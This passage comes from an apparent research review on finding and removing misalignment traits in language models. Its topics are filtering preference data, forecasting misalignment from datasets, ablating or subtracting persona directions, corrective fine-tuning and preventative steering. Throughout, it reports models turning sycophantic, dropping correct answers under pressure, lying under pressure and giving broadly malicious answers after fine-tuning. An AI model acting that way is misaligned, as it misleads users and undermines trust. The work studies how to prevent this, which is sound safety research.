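| Drop the 30,000 highest-scoring of 378,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more refusals and slightly worse maths |
| Drop every pair involving any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in maths |

The extra refusals make sense because some of the highest-scoring pairs had rewarded the model for writing something crude but fairly harmless. Without those pairs, the model gets less training to comply with such requests.

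Goodfire compared its direction with two other ways of ranking the pairs. In one, GPT-5-mini rated the toxicity of both answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers ranked pairs by how much more toxic the accepted answer was. The other used a version of LESS, which approximates influence functions by comparing gradients. It ranked training pairs by how closely their gradients resembled those of 150 examples of the harmful behaviour.

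Filtering by any of the three rankings reduced the behaviour, but the best ranking depended on how many pairs were removed. When the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs, the language model judge and the gradient method both did better than the direction. At 30,000, the direction did best. One possible explanation for the judge's results is that it identifies the most toxic pairs well but gives most of the others similar scores, so its ranking becomes close to arbitrary further down. The cosine with a direction, however, still varies among pairs that contain nothing toxic. A developer who can remove only 1% of the data might therefore do better with a judge.

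Removing whole sources had the largest effect, but it also discarded much more data. If the 20 source models had contributed equally, dropping every pair that involved at least one of four models would remove about 37% of the dataset, compared with 8% for the cut of 30,000. The 84% and 63% figures therefore come from cuts of different sizes.

The choice of sources mattered as well. The most effective set of four came from a variant of the direction method. The researchers compared each training pair separately with each of the 150 examples of the behaviour and kept the highest cosine similarity, instead of averaging the examples into one direction. This catches pairs that closely match one form of the behaviour but don't resemble the average.

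### Sycophancy spread across a whole dataset

Blank and colleagues applied the same approach to OLMo 3 7B and found almost no benefit. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, that every model in their study could answer correctly. After the model answered, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that a textbook disagreed. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

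In these objections, the user never said which answer the model should switch to. In a separate test, the user named a wrong option, and the model switched to it about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The model was therefore already sycophantic before preference training, which seems to have made it change its answers under weaker pressure.

Nothing in the training data obviously taught this. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs had more than one turn, and the researchers found just 11 in which a user corrected the model on a matter of fact. None of these rewarded the model for abandoning a correct answer. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each answer agreed with the user. About 5.9% of accepted answers and 6.4% of rejected ones showed agreement. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the accepted answer just 10.6% of the time,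 so the data appeared to train the model to be less sycophantic.

To see why dropping the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs had so little effect, suppose 5,000 pairs each push the model towards the trait by one unit and the other 255,000 do nothing. A filter that removes 60,000 pairs, including 90% of the harmful ones, removes 90% of the push. Now suppose the same total push comes equally from all 260,000 pairs, at about 0.02 units each. Removing any 60,000 pairs then removes 23% of the push. The pairs' scores will still differ because of subject, style and chance, so the ranking is no better than random selection.

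Even that 23% may have little effect, because the trait grows more slowly as the dataset gets larger. Blank and colleagues trained on random samples from the half of the data that Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B had written. With 10,000 pairs, the model gave in 14% of the time. The rate rose to 27% with 50,000 pairs and 31% with 75,000, which nearly matched the effect of the full dataset. If all 60,000 dropped pairs had come from this half, about 65,000 would have remained, enough on their own to produce most of the sycophancy.

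The failure could also mean that some pairs did matter more and the score failed to identify them. To check, the researchers used logit-linear selection, which scores pairs using a system prompt instead of a direction. They trained some models on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs and others on 25,000 random ones. With OLMo 3's own training settings, both groups were equally sycophantic, and with more aggressive settings they differed by less than three percentage points. The same method did find an especially sycophantic subset in an older preference dataset, so it can work when such a subset exists. This is fairly good evidence that the trait was spread evenly across the pairs, although neither score uses gradients, which had helped in other difficult cases.

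The sycophancy came from the contrast between answers from Qwen3-32B and the far less sycophantic Qwen3-0.6B. When the researchers replaced DPO with training the model simply to imitate the accepted answers, the sycophancy rate rose only to 21%. Six other training methods that contrast accepted and rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. The effect also appeared in Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama. Its original DPO training had slightly reduced sycophancy, but training on new pairs from the two Qwen models raised the rate from 11% to 27%.

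Blank and colleagues therefore changed which models wrote the answers. The table shows three of the combinations they tried, each with the same prompts.

| Accepted answers from | Rejected answers from | Gives in when no answer is named | Gives in when a wrong answer is named | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | Before DPO | 12% | 97% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 38% | 99% | 58% |
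| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% | 82% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 16% | 98% | 57% |

Reversing the two original models almost eliminated the behaviour on the main test, but it also made the model worse at answering questions. Some of the fall in accuracy is an artefact of the test's length limit, which the model often reached before choosing an option. But even when it chose one, it was right only about half the time. It still gave in to 82% of the objections that named a wrong answer. Reversal confirms where the trait came from, but it produces a model that few developers would want.

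Using Qwen3-14B for the rejected answers looks more practical. It kept sycophancy close to its earlier level and accuracy close to that of the original DPO model. But this kind of training relies on a quality gap between the two sources of answers, so with a narrower gap the model may also learn less of what the developer wants.

A trait can also be hard to filter because it is spread across each answer. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence in 5% of the prompts in a training set for Llama-3.1-8B. They then removed only the tokens that expressed the trait, rather than whole examples. For broad traits, removing tokens was less reliable than methods that kept the data and changed the training. Formality, for example, depends on word choice and sentence structure throughout an answer, so there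 is no small set of tokens to remove.

### Why the worst-looking examples may not matter most

A developer who doesn't trust the scores might instead remove the examples that look most harmful. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of career advice, all of it wrong or unsafe, and about 45% of the model's answers to general questions became misaligned. They then removed 20% of the examples, chosen by different methods, and retrained the model 12 times for each method.

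Removing examples at random barely changed the misalignment rate. Removing the examples ranked highest by influence functions reduced it to about 40%, and removing those ranked lowest raised it to almost 55%. The researchers also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful requests and answers. Removing the examples WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

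When the researchers mixed good and bad advice in equal parts, WildGuard separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998. (AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance.) The influence scores had an AUROC of only 0.917 but were at least as effective for filtering. This is possible because a classifier can have a perfect AUROC without identifying which bad examples do the most damage.

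When the researchers trained on small subsets of the data instead of removing them, examples that WildGuard rated as more harmful still generally led to more misalignment, although the differences were mostly smaller than with influence scores. The influence scores may also partly measure how well an example teaches the narrow task. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the data gave bad career advice a little under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset.

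Training on a random 5% of the bad advice, about 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. A filter that misses 5% of the bad examples could therefore leave enough to misalign a model trained only on those, but in practice the good data dilutes them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that in earlier experiments on GPT-4o by Wang and colleagues, it took about 25% incorrect data to cause emergent misalignment with health advice and about 75% with code. A filter may only have to bring the share of bad examples below a threshold, which depends on the subject.

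The most influential examples also differed between models. Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on several sizes of Qwen and Llama, and influence scores worked best on the model that produced them. Scores from another model still helped, but less. A developer who has cleaned a dataset for one model may therefore need to compute new scores before using it on another.

Drake and Eberstadt compared whole datasets instead of single examples. They rated how explicitly harmful four datasets were, then trained every weight of Qwen2.5-32B on each one and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

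| Training data | Explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The least explicit dataset caused the least misalignment, but among the other three, the more explicit datasets caused less. Extreme sports advice was the most explicit and caused less than a third as much misalignment as bad medical advice. This shows that ranking datasets by how harmful they look can put them in the wrong order. It does not establish that explicitness makes data safer, because there were only four datasets and a single training run for each setting.

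The danger of a dataset also depends on how the developer trains on it. Over four further runs with the insecure code, the instruction-tuned model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% of the time after full fine-tuning. Both rates are low, but the data and starting model were the same, so a risk score computed only from those two would be the same for both methods.

Drake and Eberstadt did find a measure that ranked the four datasets correctly: how much the loss on each dataset would change if they moved the trained model's activations along a misalignment direction. The change was close to zero for code and largest for medical advice. But they measured this after training, so it is more useful for explaining a result than for preventing it.

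Their work also suggests being careful about where a trait direction comes from. They built one direction from the model's behaviour, by subtracting its average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. They built others from the text of the four training datasets. The cosine similarity between the behavioural direction and the directions from text was only −0.05 to 0.14. (They first rescaled the activations, so that a few directions with very large variation would not dominate the comparison.)

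A direction can be useful even if its similarity to the behavioural direction is low. Drake and Eberstadt built a persona vector with the standard method of contrasting system prompts, and its similarity to the behavioural direction was only 0.07 to 0.17. Yet adding this vector to the activations made all three models they tried misaligned, while none of the directions from training text had more effect than a random direction of the same length. A developer who wants to screen data with a new direction should first check that steering with it produces the trait, because a direction built from bad examples may mostly represent their subject matter.

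### Forecasting misalignment from the text

The main alternative to using activations is to have a language model read the data and predict what training on it will do. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called AlignmentForecastBench, with over 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including sycophancy and deception. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will meaningfully increase one of these failures. To find the right answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave each one 200 multiple-choice questions per failure, each with one misaligned option.

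Frontier models forecast poorly when asked only for a probability. Their AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, and on a test balanced so that half the possible failures occurred, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were right about half the time. Models that forecast how training would affect them did slightly worse than chance.

The researchers got much better results by splitting the task into parts:

1. A GPT-5 agent searches the dataset and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model.
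2. A language model reads the report and rates how consistently the data pushes towards the failure in question. The highest such rating across all the failures serves as a measure of how broadly the data encourages misbehaviour.
3. A logistic regression combines these two ratings with how often the failure occurred in earlier experiments and how often the target model already chose the misaligned options.

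This system reached an AUROC of 0.801 on held-out datasets and on five models more capable than any in its training set. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases led to a failure, so always predicting 22% would score about 0.17. The system is useful for deciding which datasets to examine more closely, but it makes too many mistakes to approve a dataset without further checks.

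GPT-5.6 Sol reached an AUROC of 0.785 when given the same four numbers in its prompt. So most of the improvement seems to come from the careful reading of the data and the record of earlier experiments, while the regression mainly improves the calibration of the probabilities.

A forecast for a whole dataset doesn't identify which examples to remove, so Chen, Lee and colleagues gave the forecast and its reasoning to a classifier that judged each example. They repeated the process until the predicted risk fell to a normal level. They tested the method on 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a widely used set of synthetic conversations. All 1,000 had passed OpenAI's content filter for fine-tuning data.

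On the multiple-choice test, this filter led to the least added misalignment for all four models the researchers trained, although for one model it tied with a classifier that had not seen the forecast. Removing half the data at random was the worst option for three of the four. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the filter and the random cut removed different amounts of data. When they deleted the same number of examples at random as the filter had removed, the results were mixed.

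They also ran a more realistic test on GPT-4.1 with Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic in which one model holds long conversations with another to look for bad behaviour. Training on the filtered data raised the misalignment score by 0.09, versus 0.13 for the unfiltered data, but the difference was within the margin of error. The advantage appeared only in the longest audits, of 30 turns. The researchers suggest that the filter may be too closely tied to multiple-choice questions, because the forecaster learned from answers to them.

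Reading the text has the advantage of working for proprietary models whose activations are not available to the developer. No experiment has yet compared this forecaster with a trait direction on the same data. The forecaster would probably have done poorly on OLMo 3's preference data too, since Claude Sonnet 5 had read every pair and found no sign that the accepted answers were more sycophantic than the rejected ones.

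## Editing the trained model: subtracting or removing a direction

Filtering helps only a developer who can retrain the model. Someone who has downloaded a fine-tuned model without its training data has to work with the model as it is, and a developer who first notices a trait after release may have to do the same. Editing the finished model, called post-hoc editing, also avoids the need to find the training examples responsible for the trait, an approach that didn't work for OLMo 3's sycophancy.

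### Subtraction and ablation

The simplest edit is steering, which subtracts a fixed amount of the direction from the activation $\mathbf{h}$ at a chosen layer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}$ has length one and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Many papers keep $\mathbf{v}$ at its original length, so their values of $\alpha$ are on different scales. The change happens while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged.

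Ablation subtracts exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}$$

The result always has a projection of zero, because $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v})$ and $\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{v} = 1$.

The toy direction $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$ shows how subtracting a direction differs from removing it. The first activation below comes from the bad advice about a neighbour, and the second from a much milder answer.

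| Activation | Projection | After ablation | After subtracting $2\mathbf{v}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2.0 | (0.8, −0.6), projection 0 | (0.8, −0.6), projection 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 | (0.08, −0.06), projection 0 | (−0.7, −1.1), projection −1.3 |

For the bad advice, the two edits give the same result. For the milder answer, subtracting $2\mathbf{v}$ takes the projection from 0.7 to −1.3, which is further from zero. A weaker setting of $\alpha = 0.7$ reduces the milder answer's projection to zero but leaves the bad advice with a projection of 1.3. The projection varies across prompts and tokens, so any fixed strength will be too strong for some and too weak for others.

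Ablation removes however much of the direction each activation contains, but zero isn't necessarily the right target. In the earlier example, the original model's answer about the neighbour had a projection of 1.1, whereas ablation reduces the projection of the bad advice to zero. Ablation may also remove something the model needs, since a model that can't represent malice could be worse at recognising a threat in a user's message.

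One way round both problems is to act only when the projection is unusually high, and then to move it to a normal level. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, proposed two methods of this kind. They steered towards honesty, so they acted on tokens whose honesty projection was too low. For an unwanted trait, the first method becomes

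$$\mathbf{h}' = \begin{cases}\mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h} - s)\,\mathbf{v} & \text{if } \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h} > m\\ \mathbf{h} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $m$ comes from a simple classifier trained to separate good answers from bad ones, and the target $s$ comes from the typical projection of good answers. With $m = 1.5$ and $s = 1.1$, the bad advice moves to (1.46, 0.28), which has a projection of 1.1, and the milder answer doesn't change. The second method reflects the activation across the threshold, so a projection of 2.0 becomes 1.0. With this method, a token just over the threshold moves only slightly.

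### Writing the edit into the weights

Steering and ablation at run time need extra code. To release a model that doesn't depend on it, a developer can build ablation into the weights. The layers of a language model communicate through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. If $W$ is a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, the edited matrix is

$$W' = W - \mathbf{v}\,(\mathbf{v}^{\top}W)$$

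For any input $\mathbf{x}$, this gives $W'\mathbf{x} = W\mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot W\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}$, which is the ablation formula applied to the matrix's output. The matrix can no longer write anything along $\mathbf{v}$. To get the same effect as ablation at every layer, the developer has to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the token embedding matrix, because any unedited matrix can still add a component along $\mathbf{v}$.

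*Thomson* (2026) describes a version designed to disturb other behaviour less. It replaces the fixed edit with

$$W' = W + \mathbf{b}\,(\mathbf{v}^{\top}W), \qquad \mathbf{b} = -\lambda\mathbf{v} + \mathbf{b}_{\perp}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the fraction of the direction to remove. The vector $\mathbf{b}_{\perp}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{v}$, so it has no effect on that fraction and the developer can choose it freely. The method chooses it using the Fisher information $F_i$, an estimate of how strongly the model's predictions respond to a change in coordinate $i$ of the output. If the cost of an edit is the sum of $F_i b_i^2$, the cheapest choice is

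$$b_i = -\lambda\,\frac{v_i/F_i}{\sum_j v_j^2/F_j}$$

When all the $F_i$ are equal, this reduces to ordinary ablation. Suppose predictions are four times as sensitive to the first coordinate as to the second. With $\lambda = 1$, the activation (2, 1) then goes to about (1.59, −1.19), rather than the (0.8, −0.6) that ordinary ablation gives. Its projection is still zero, but the first coordinate moves by only 0.41 instead of 1.2, while the second moves further. The method also searches over different directions, layers and strengths, and scores each edited model for misalignment and changes in its abilities.

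### How much misalignment an edit removes

The results varied between models from the start. OpenAI steered several misaligned versions of GPT-4o away from the toxic persona feature. This almost completely suppressed the misalignment in the model fine-tuned on insecure code but left much more of it in the one fine-tuned on bad legal advice.

Drake and Eberstadt ran a more detailed test on Qwen2.5-32B after full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. While the model answered general questions, they ablated its own misalignment direction, built from its misaligned and aligned answers, and several other directions. Each rate comes from 800 answers.

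| Direction ablated | Where | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.4% |
| The model's own | Most effective group of layers | 9.8% |
| The model's own | All layers | 3.1%, with less coherent text |
| Random | Same kind of edit | About 22% |
| From a model trained on insecure code | Same kind of edit | No useful reduction |
| General persona vector | Last layer | 27.3% |
| General persona vector | All layers | 7.6%, with little coherent text |

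The last two rows come from a second run, in which the rate was 21.0% without ablation and 10.1% after ablating the model's own direction.

The random direction serves as a control, because any disturbance might reduce bad behaviour by making the model worse at everything. Ablating the random direction did not reduce bad behaviour here, so the effect of ablating the model's own direction was specific to that direction, although nearly half of the misaligned answers remained.

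The figures for ablation at all layers overstate the improvement. Drake and Eberstadt count misaligned answers as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones, so a loss of coherence by itself lowers the rate. When they ablated the general persona vector at every layer, only 26% of the answers were coherent prose. The 7.6% of all answers that were misaligned therefore made up about 29% of the coherent ones, almost exactly the share before ablation. Lost coherence may also partly explain the 3.1% rate for the model's own direction.

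Ablation also left some of the behaviour in place in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which tested an 80-layer model that sometimes derailed into an unwanted mode of response. The experiment took the direction from layer 40 but removed it at all 80 layers, because later layers can restore the component after an edit at a single layer. In two separate halves of the experiment, derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 and from 23 to 5 out of 50. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but had no comparable effect on derailing. The two halves produced similar directions (cosine similarity 0.82), so the result doesn't depend much on which examples defined the direction.

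One possible explanation for the remainder is that a trait occupies several directions. A developer can ablate a whole subspace by removing the component along each of $k$ perpendicular directions of length one:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}_i$$

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried this on Qwen2.5-14B. To find the subspace, Nadaf ran the original model on the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, differences in length or style, which can contaminate the usual method, could not affect the result.

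Ablating this subspace from a model that was already misaligned removed 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval: 17% to 52%), while ablating a random subspace removed none. So ablating several directions was not enough to remove the misalignment completely. Either the fine-tuned model had other ways of expressing the trait, or ablation at this stage was too weak. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

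Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights, and none of them worked. The first was meant to separate the model's standing misalignment from its ability to portray a bad character on request, but removing what should have been the misalignment alone damaged the ability more. The second subtracted the part of fine-tuning's total weight change that lay along the persona subspace. That part was only 0.3% of the change by size, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment. The third projected the subspace out of matrices that write to the residual stream, but the edited model was as easy to push back into misalignment as before.

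These failures don't rule out every weight edit. All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weight directions, and the translated directions overlapped with the misalignment direction about as much as expected by chance. Nadaf found other weight directions where fine-tuning had concentrated its changes, but did not try editing those after training.

### Why the direction should come from the model itself

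The failure of the general persona vector in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment is surprising, because adding it to the activations had made other versions of the model misaligned. Evidently a direction can produce a trait without being the one a particular fine-tuned model uses to express it. So showing that steering with a direction produces a trait doesn't establish that removing the direction will repair a damaged model.

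The opposite can also happen. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four small models from different families on insecure code. Each model's direction was its average activation after fine-tuning minus its average before, on the same prompts, so subtracting all of it cancels the average shift that training caused. Syed then counted how many answers to 115 non-programming questions contained stray code.

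| Model | Before steering | After subtracting its own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 17 |

These directions could suppress the behaviour, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect in three of the models, and the evidence for Gemma was borderline. Adding the direction to the original models raised the count only for Qwen, from 4 to 14.

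Stray code is a much narrower problem than malice. Syed's edit changed the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt, which can directly affect only the first token of the answer, so much of the benefit may have come from keeping answers from starting with code.

Syed also translated each model's direction into the activation spaces of the other three. Six of the twelve translations reduced the stray code substantially, by 13 to 46 answers, but random or perpendicular directions of the same length worked about as well in these tests. The reductions therefore seem to come from disturbing the model rather than correcting it. Without the random controls, they would have looked like successful repairs and like evidence that different models share a direction.

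Within one model family, the evidence is more divided. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues took a direction from one misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B and used it to suppress misalignment in two others. Nadaf found that training the same model on bad medical, financial or sports advice shifted its activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes. But in the 32B model, Drake and Eberstadt found little overlap between the directions from different datasets. The closest pair, insecure code and bad medical advice, had a cosine similarity of 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for separate training runs on the same insecure code.

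Some of this disagreement comes from how the researchers measured similarity. Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the activations, as in their comparison with directions from training text, which lowered the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The 32B experiments also used full fine-tuning for the advice datasets, while the 14B models that Nadaf compared used LoRA. But the result a developer would care about is that ablating the insecure-code direction from the medical model failed, which is true however similarity is measured.

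Herbster and colleagues report a case where a direction from before fine-tuning did help. They fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which lowered its score from 56.3% to 46.2% on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction from the original model raised the score to 79.4% with their first method and 74.6% with their second. They conclude that a direction from a trusted checkpoint stays usable after later fine-tuning.

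That is good evidence that steering improves honesty, but weaker evidence that it reversed the effects of fine-tuning. The steered model scored far higher than the original model, and the same methods raised the score of a model without the harmful fine-tuning to 81.2% and 75.5%. The steering seems to raise both versions to about the same level of honesty. An honesty direction may therefore transfer well because honesty is a target both versions share, whereas a misalignment direction has to match the particular change a dataset caused.

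Current evidence suggests that the model being repaired is the best source for a direction that represents its misalignment. Directions from its original checkpoint or a closely related version may work, but they need testing against random directions first. However, Drake and Eberstadt built the model's own direction from answers to the same eight questions they used to measure the effect of ablating it. This may have given it some advantage over the general persona vector, which they built from different questions.

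Using the model's own direction also requires enough examples of the bad behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt computed each of their directions from between 38 and 177 misaligned answers. One of their fine-tuned models produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent ones, so they couldn't compute a direction for it. A trait that appears once in several hundred answers could still matter a great deal in a widely used product, but a developer would have to generate a very large number of answers to edit it out this way.

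### Damage to other abilities

OpenAI described steering as feeling like a "blunt instrument". When steering was strong enough to make an aligned model misaligned, some of the model's answers were incoherent or ended abruptly. Suppressing a trait can also damage the text, though usually less than inducing one does.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, measured this damage for six traits, including evil and sycophancy, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. As they increased the strength, coherence eventually fell whether they amplified or suppressed a trait, but it fell sooner and more steeply with amplification. MMLU scores hardly changed, staying within 0.5% of the original for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where the open-ended answers had become incoherent. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to pick the correct option, so it can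 miss that the model no longer writes sensible paragraphs.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the damage to steering in the residual stream, which carries information about everything the model is processing. A trait vector computed there also picks up some information unrelated to the trait, and a strong edit amplifies it. They therefore looked for where the trait enters the stream, which led them to attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. The two models have about 30 heads per layer.

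If head $i$ contributes $\mathbf{u}_i$ to a layer's trait vector $\mathbf{u}$, its score is

$$s_i = \mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}$$

In each model, the same three heads in one layer scored highest for all six traits. Switching off high-scoring heads in Qwen sharply reduced the trait without harming coherence or MMLU scores. Switching off random heads did not sharply reduce it.

Steering only these three heads worked much better than ordinary steering in the residual stream. Scores out of 100 measured how well each method controlled the trait while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For suppressing humour in Llama, the three heads scored 100 and residual-stream steering scored 40.7. For suppressing chronic helplessness, the scores were 99.4 and 63.6. Across both suppression and amplification, the three heads did best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The exceptions on Llama all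 involved making the model more harmful, which doesn't matter when the goal is to remove an unwanted trait.

These traits came from system prompts, so the experiment doesn't establish that the same heads carry a trait learned through fine-tuning. The method may also be harder to use on larger models. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, Izawa and colleagues found such heads in several layers instead of one.

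Herbster and colleagues reduced the damage by changing when they steered the model rather than where. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B malicious system prompts that made them dishonest or dismissive, then compared fixed-strength steering with two threshold methods for deciding when to steer. At their best settings, all three methods largely restored the wanted behaviour. Fixed-strength steering lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. A drop in MMLU can therefore be a sign of damage, although a stable score doesn't rule it out.

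The reflection method preserved these abilities best. The method that moves activations to a fixed target did nearly as well, except when steering Llama towards honesty. There, many ordinary prompts fell on the dishonest side of the threshold, so the method altered answers that had nothing to do with honesty. A threshold helps only if neutral text falls on the side the method leaves unchanged, which a developer can check beforehand.

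Over five or ten turns, fixed-strength steering also made the model repeat its own sentences and phrases more than either threshold method did. When the trait was dismissiveness, the model also became less coherent as the conversation went on. A single-turn test would miss both problems.

### A short corrective fine-tune

A developer can also repair a model by training it a little more on good examples. OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 30 training steps and a total of 120 examples, its misalignment score was 0%. Wang and colleagues report that repair generally takes a few hundred benign examples. They attribute the repair to good examples suppressing the persona feature that the bad ones strengthened.

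Corrective fine-tuning requires no trait direction. It also works on proprietary models whose providers offer fine-tuning but no access to activations. The result is an ordinary set of weights, so the repaired model needs no additional code. Two earlier studies found that simpler methods such as prompting or fine-tuning did better than steering, though Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the gap to poorly chosen data and layers in the steering methods. Even so, corrective fine-tuning is the obvious baseline for any edit to beat.

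The choice of examples affects how well retraining on good data works. OpenAI found that the good data could work even when it was unrelated to the original bad data. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) tested models misaligned by bad medical advice and found that a short round of training on corrected medical answers worked better than the same amount of training on ordinary chat. Corrections to other medical questions did about as well as corrections to the questions in the harmful dataset, so someone who has the model but not its training data could write new examples, provided they know roughly which subject caused the problem. Asking the writer of the corrections to sound especially careful and harm-avoiding added no measurable benefit.

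Epifano also tested correcting bad examples instead of removing them. In a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, one version of the training data left out a quarter of the bad examples, and another kept those prompts but corrected the answers. Training on the corrected version produced less misalignment, and the advantage was larger when half of the bad examples were corrected. Correcting an example removes its bad influence, as deleting it does, and also trains the model against the bad behavior.

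Corrective fine-tuning doesn't always fully restore the original behaviour. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that handles images and text described an unrelated skydiving scene when shown a picture after harmful fine-tuning. A judge scored the answer 95 out of 100 for misalignment. After further training on benign data, the model's answer scored 55 and was still judgemental and stereotyped. Even a score near zero on standard questions can be misleading, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that a version of GPT-4o repaired with 10,000 good examples still gave some misaligned answers under a coding system prompt.

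## Acting during training: the option between filtering and editing

Training-time methods change what the model learns from its training data, which helps developers who need to keep all of that data. The examples that instil an unwanted trait may also teach the skill the developer wants, and in data like OLMo 3's preference pairs there may be no small subset whose removal would help. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models may not want to rewrite the customers' datasets, but it controls the training procedure.

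Training-time methods are possible because a model can usually fit the same examples in more than one way. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or it could become malicious in general. Either change would make the training answers more likely. These methods try to make the general change less useful for lowering the loss, or they penalize it.

### Preventative steering

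In preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed, the developer adds the unwanted trait's direction to the activations at a chosen layer, for every token, until training ends:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

A toy calculation shows why making a model more evil during training can keep it from becoming evil. Suppose the model's own projection onto the evil direction is 1.1, and the training answers are easiest to predict when the later layers receive a projection of 2.0. Let the loss be the squared distance from 2.0, and suppose training can change only the model's own projection.

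| Amount added | Projection the later layers receive | Loss before training | Model's own projection after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.81 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.21 | 0 |

Without steering, training raises the model's own projection to 2.0, so the model acquires the trait. If the developer adds 2, the later layers receive too much of the direction, and training lowers the model's own projection to compensate. Once the developer stops adding the direction, the model's projection is 0, lower than where it started.

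Grant and colleagues found the same reversal in Qwen2.5-7B. Evil training answers normally push the activations slightly towards the evil direction, but with steering they pushed them away from it. After training, with the steering switched off, the model's projection onto that direction was lower than the original model's, whereas training without steering had raised it. The loss also followed the toy pattern. Weak steering lowered the loss and roughly cancelled the push towards evil, but steering strong enough to protect the model well raised the loss.

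To check that this push matters, they trained the model without steering and altered the gradient directly. Ordinary training on evil data gave an evil score of 76 out of 100. Forcing the gradient to push away from the evil direction reduced the score to 9, and forcing it towards that direction raised it to 94. Altering the gradient along a random direction changed little. The altered models eventually lost all coherence, so the experiment is evidence about the mechanism but not a usable defence.

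Removing the gradient's component along the evil direction gave a score of 78, about the same as ordinary training. The model could still acquire the trait through the rest of the gradient, and preventing this required an active push in the opposite direction.

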